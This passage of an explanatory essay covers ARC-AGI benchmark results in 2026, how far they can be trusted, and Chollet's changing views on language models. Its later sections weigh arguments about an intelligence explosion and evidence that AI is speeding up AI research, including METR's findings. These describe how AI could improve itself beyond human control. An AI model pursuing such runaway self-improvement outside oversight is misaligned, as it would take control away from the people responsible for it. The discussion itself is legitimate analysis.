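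OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own later tests support its result. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter, for less than half the cost ($19,285 against $48,090). More reasoning on each move raised the standard score to 62.7% but made almost no difference with the adapter.

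The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because they all get the same treatment, but the adapter is closer to how people use the models, so it better measures what they can do. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks a company may use general-purpose settings if it didn't build them for this test and offers them to every customer. Testers should also disclose the settings and the cost.

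Outsiders have also built harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models scored about 99%. But the researchers reran the games that had gone badly, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better score. Anyone can also study the public games while building a harness. So these results are good evidence that the method helps, but weak evidence of how well the systems would do on unfamiliar games.

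GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize's testers saw it write a game's mechanics as logical rules and invent its own shorthand to track the game's state.

### The 2026 prize

The foundation announced the results of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition on 4 December, and Faisal reported that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and received roughly $450,000 in score and paper prizes. ARC Prize had already announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that this would be the test's last year on Kaggle.

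The competition on ARC-AGI-3 had a separate winner, the research company Tufa Labs, whose offline agent scored 72.56% with its own harness. The $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won a milestone prize in June, with an agent that played by writing and running Python code. The team found that hand-made tools hurt its score and better base models helped, according to ARC Prize (2026).

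*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, but the system's four graphics cards have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder therefore removed some parts of the model and stored others at three bits per parameter, then retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy.

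For a grid puzzle, several copies of the model separately write programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs, and test them on the examples. Another agent inspects the results and revises the candidate answers. For a game, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code, which it can still read after the earlier conversation has dropped out of its memory. The system doesn't retrain on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in the conversation and those files.

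With this custom harness, the best versions scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the leaderboards that Kaggle shows during the contest. Frieder credits many small design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough. A respectable score doesn't require a huge model. Faisal reports that a very different entry, a model with only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, got 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, which would have easily won the year before.

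The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

Developers trained many of these systems on puzzles like the ones in the test. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles, and NVARC generated its own. The rules allow this, and the foundation publishes training puzzles for the purpose. The leaderboard doesn't lower a system's score to account for this training, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence would.

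There are also signs that commercial models are familiar with the ARC format. The models receive the grids as numbers, but in its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize noted that one model had used the right colour names for those numbers, though the prompt didn't mention colours or ARC. Its training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles. Familiarity with the format doesn't give a model the answers, but it makes the test less novel than its designers intended.

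A system can also get the right result for the wrong reason. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that clicking teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be passed without understanding this. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Because later levels count for more, it scored about 2% on that game. The grid puzzles have no second level to expose such a mistake. In the *PotARCin* tests described earlier, models often produced the right grid and then failed to use the same rule in another way.

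Results on hidden test sets are the best evidence that systems haven't memorized the solutions. Chen's system scored 91.25% on puzzles that had never been public, running on machines with no internet connection, so it can't have looked up or memorized the answers. Commercial models score about the same on the semi-private puzzles (95.8% for GPT-6.2), so leaks are unlikely to explain much of their success. However, systems could still have practiced on similar puzzles, and developers can still prepare them for the public games. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

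GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, according to ARC Prize. This result is harder to explain away because a model that had only memorized the style of the games would still have to discover each game's rules, and wrong guesses use up actions. Astra was efficient with experience, which is what Chollet's formula counts. But the action count leaves out everything the model writes between moves, and Astra's 99.9% score with the adapter was expensive, at about $19,000 in computing.

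Cost is a much weaker objection for the grid puzzles than it was in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, Kaggle entries have a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. OpenAI's o3 had needed about $20 a puzzle to score 75.7% on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

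## Why does Chollet doubt that language models are general and that AI threatens human survival?

Chollet doubts that language models can cope with situations unlike those in their training data. He also doubts that AI will improve itself so fast that humans lose control of it. He explained the first doubt at length on 11 June 2024, the day the ARC Prize opened, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

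### The argument of June 2024

Chollet described a language model as an "interpolative memory". Training fits a very large curve to human-written text, and the model answers by reading off points on that curve. More data and more parameters let it store more patterns, so it becomes useful for more tasks. Chollet had said for years that scaling up would keep making models more useful in this way, but he thought it added only skill. "Generality is not specificity scaled up," he told Patel, because there are infinitely many possible skills and nobody can train a model on them all.

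Patel brought up GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the best models scored about 95%. One problem asks how many of 30 students are not 11, 12 or 13 years old, if a tenth are 11, a fifth are 12 and a third are 13. The answer is 30 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 11. Chollet replied that a model can recall a template for this kind of problem and fill in the new numbers. He didn't mind calling that reasoning, but he cared about the ability to build a new procedure when no stored template fits.

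Part of his evidence was how models handled the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said they could do shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. Anyone who understands the method can shift by nine as easily as by three, so the models had apparently memorized particular cases.

Patel asked why that matters if a model is trained on nearly everything. Chollet replied that the world keeps changing. Many insects survive on genetically fixed behaviour, and if the human environment had been equally predictable, evolution would have given us fixed behaviour too.

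Chollet also blamed OpenAI for delaying AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He said it had led the large laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that the excitement it created had drawn money and people away from every other approach. LLMs, he said, had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", a remark TechRadar used as its quote of the day on 3 October 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can check how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but Chollet also called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and that claim looks much less plausible now that systems built on them have done so well on his own tests.

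### Patel's objections

Patel's hardest example for Chollet was Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after Google's researchers gave it a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its training data. Patel complained that when models do deal with novelty, "you just call it interpolation." Chollet had no evidence for his explanation, and it could be used to dismiss almost any success.

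Patel also pointed out that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorized" algebra. Chollet said that school is mostly memorization and that people always mix recall with reasoning. He conceded that language models generalize to some degree, because they have too few parameters to store everything separately and must compress what they learn into reusable pieces. He also agreed that the models cover the early part of a spectrum that leads to human intelligence. But he thought that a curve fitted to data could only generalize locally, to cases close to the examples, and that going further needed a different kind of model.

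Chollet said that an employer would notice that a remote programmer was really a language model "probably on the first day." He also predicted that there would be more, not fewer, software engineers in five years, by June 2029.

### How Chollet's view changed

Chollet told Patel he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to something truly new. He was "pretty skeptical" that a model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. OpenAI's o3 scored above 80% six months later.

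He revised his view immediately. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes his analysis from December 2024, in which he still held that models struggle with novelty when they answer in a single pass. But he wrote that o3 "overcomes this by generating and executing its own programs", meaning its chains of thought, or written reasoning. He thought o3 searched through possible chains, presumably with a second model evaluating which were promising. OpenAI hadn't published the details, so Chollet was partly guessing. If he was right, o3 resembled the guided program search he had recommended to Patel.

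In his review of 2025 for ARC Prize, Knoop credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" (some ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and ranked their invention alongside that of LLMs. But he thought they worked reliably only in fields that the underlying model's training covered well and where answers could be checked. He thought AGI still needed new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning, and he expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas too.

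GPT-6 Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, using the provider adapter. Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which doesn't give the new year. In an analysis of Astra that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize acknowledged that it had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did. The foundation still didn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

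### Which of the doubts about language models held up?

Chollet was right that scaling up pretraining (the initial training to predict text) wouldn't be enough. On ARC, the large gains came only with test-time adaptation. But many of his opponents in the debate already agreed with this. Patel's optimistic friends expected developers to add deliberate reasoning to the models by rewarding chains of thought that led to correct answers. They thought this would be fairly straightforward and happen within a couple of years, while Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part". The optimists had the better forecast on this point, since OpenAI announced o3, which it had trained in roughly that way, half a year later.

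Whether "new ideas" were needed depends on what counts as new. Training models to reason was a real advance, but it built on LLMs, and the big laboratories made it while doing what Chollet called some variation of the same thing. The architecture may have changed too. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, cites a report by The Information that Astra runs information through the same block of its network several times, so more of its reasoning happens internally. If the report is right, this is another new idea, though it still modifies the standard design.

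Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, saw Astra's performance as vindication. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra wrote such models. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is and that he expects trouble on open-ended tasks. Chollet could claim some of the credit too, since he had also said that AI would need to construct explicit programs. But neither expected a language model to be so good at writing the symbols itself. In June 2024 Chollet wanted an outer search program guided by neural networks.

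The claim that systems built on language models can't adapt to novelty can no longer be defended. Astra's efficiency at learning unfamiliar games is very close to the evidence Chollet had asked for. The ability may not extend far beyond small, tidy games, but that is a much weaker claim than the one he made to Patel.

Critics could use this history to accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts. In June 2024 Patel asked him whether a model that scored 80% on ARC would put us on track for AGI, and Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes". After o3 scored higher than that, a second and then a third version of ARC followed, and a fourth is on its way.

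As far as AGI itself goes, the charge is mostly unfair. In the same interview Chollet said that an ARC solution probably wouldn't be AGI in itself, only a "huge milestone", and he was already planning a second version. He also wanted the score to come from a model that hadn't trained on puzzles made to anticipate the test. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Anyone using that criterion has to keep making new tests until they run out. (It won't fit ARC-AGI-4 very well if that test asks for original ideas, which regular people don't find easy.)

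The charge is stronger for LLMs. Chollet responds that reasoning models work differently from the ones he criticized. They do, and he had said in advance what the earlier models lacked. But o3 is still a language model with further training, and Patel had described that training to him. If a system stops counting as an LLM once it can adapt, then "LLMs can't adapt" is true by definition and doesn't help predict what the laboratories will build next.

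### The case against an intelligence explosion

Whether LLMs are general and whether AI is dangerous are separate questions. Someone might think LLMs are a dead end and still fear whatever replaces them. Marcus doubts that LLMs are enough but also worries that the world isn't ready for the risks of systems like Astra. Chollet is trying to build a more efficient learner at Ndea, and if he succeeds, the limits of LLMs won't offer much protection. His main argument about runaway AI predates modern LLMs and doesn't mention them.

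Chollet made that argument in an essay dated 27 November 2017. Early readers knew it as "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", but the title on Chollet's website has the milder "Implausibility". The hypothesis it attacks goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the key issue is the return on reinvested intelligence. If a first improvement is worth 10 points and each improvement leads to another half as large, the total approaches 20 points (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …) but never exceeds it. If each leads to a slightly larger one, growth speeds up until some other resource runs short.

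Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* on 6 December 2017.

Chollet's first premise is that all intelligence is specialized. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also suggested that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in assumptions about hands, eyes and a mouth.

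Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and nearly all of those are patternless noise, whereas the real world is orderly. He used coin flips to show how one method can still be more general than another. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin. Laplace's rule instead estimates the chance of heads as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

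after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at 50%, gets close to 73% on that same coin within a couple of hundred flips, and works for every other biased coin as well. People are more general still, since they can also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by the essay and called the theorem trivial.

Yudkowsky is right about this premise. The theorem applies equally to humans and chimpanzees, and humans still reached the Moon. Chollet seems to have moved away from the essay's wording. In 2017 he wrote that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", but in 2024 he told Patel that "we have general intelligence" and that this makes us unique.

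The second premise is that environment and culture limit what any single mind can do. A brilliant person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. On this view, most of our intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, and civilization as a whole designs AI. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things like technology.

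Yudkowsky answered that human geniuses are a poor guide to what machines could do, because all human brains have nearly the same size and design. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no primate could. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Its success shows that we can't infer the limits of machines from the limits of humans. It is weaker evidence about science, because a program can simulate Go perfectly and tell who won, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Chollet was right that a mind needs an environment to learn from, but he didn't show that this learning must be slow, and a computer system can start with much of civilization's written knowledge.

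The third premise is that self-improving systems face obstacles that slow their progress. Science is one such system, since it uses its discoveries to make more. Chollet argued that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half-century, despite far greater resources. Researchers need longer training, their fields get narrower and coordination gets harder. He concluded that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice".

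Yudkowsky's counterexample was the world economy, which reinvests its output and has grown exponentially for a long time. That is enough to refute a universal rule, though growth of 3% a year, which doubles an economy about every 23 years, is hardly an explosion. He broadly agreed that recent science has been roughly linear but blamed human bureaucracies, with little evidence. His better point was that every new scientist has to start learning from scratch, while a machine's knowledge can be copied. Diminishing returns do make an explosion harder, but Chollet didn't establish that they always prevent one. They may also be hard to reconcile with Ndea's hope of becoming a factory for rapid scientific advancement.

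### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Chollet wrote in 2017 that "better brains" would not qualitatively affect the improvement already under way. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has since found some evidence on this. It investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR's investigators thought AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing.

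Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that it would take roughly ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

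In these figures, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, which is the kind of friction Chollet would expect, but doubling the pace is still a large effect. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling isn't enough to tell whether it will compound, and METR had to remove from the public report most of the evidence it found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the speedup to AI.

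The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant something broader than the October report measured. An intelligence explosion remains unproven, but Chollet seems to have been wrong to be confident that AI wouldn't change the pace of AI research. ARC Prize said in September that it was exploring how future tests might evaluate recursive self-improvement.

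### The danger Chollet did worry about

Chollet published his second essay on risk, *What worries me about AI*, on 28 March 2018, while he was at Google. It is about manipulation, which doesn't require AGI. Companies that collect enough personal data can build psychological profiles that may predict people's behaviour better than those people could themselves. One of Chollet's examples was predicting, a few days ahead, when somebody will start a new relationship. A company that also controls its users' news feeds can use these profiles to push users in the direction it wants, by choosing what they see, measuring how they react and adjusting the next selection.

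His remedy was to give people control over the algorithms, so that they could use AI to pursue their own goals. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, a sympathetic summary from May 2018, compared the essay to an "Oppenheimer moment", in which an insider warns the public about his own field. Chollet's website still lists "steerable recommendation engines" among his main interests. It lists no later essay on AI's dangers, and both of his essays on the subject predate GPT-3, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks about the risks from a system like Astra.
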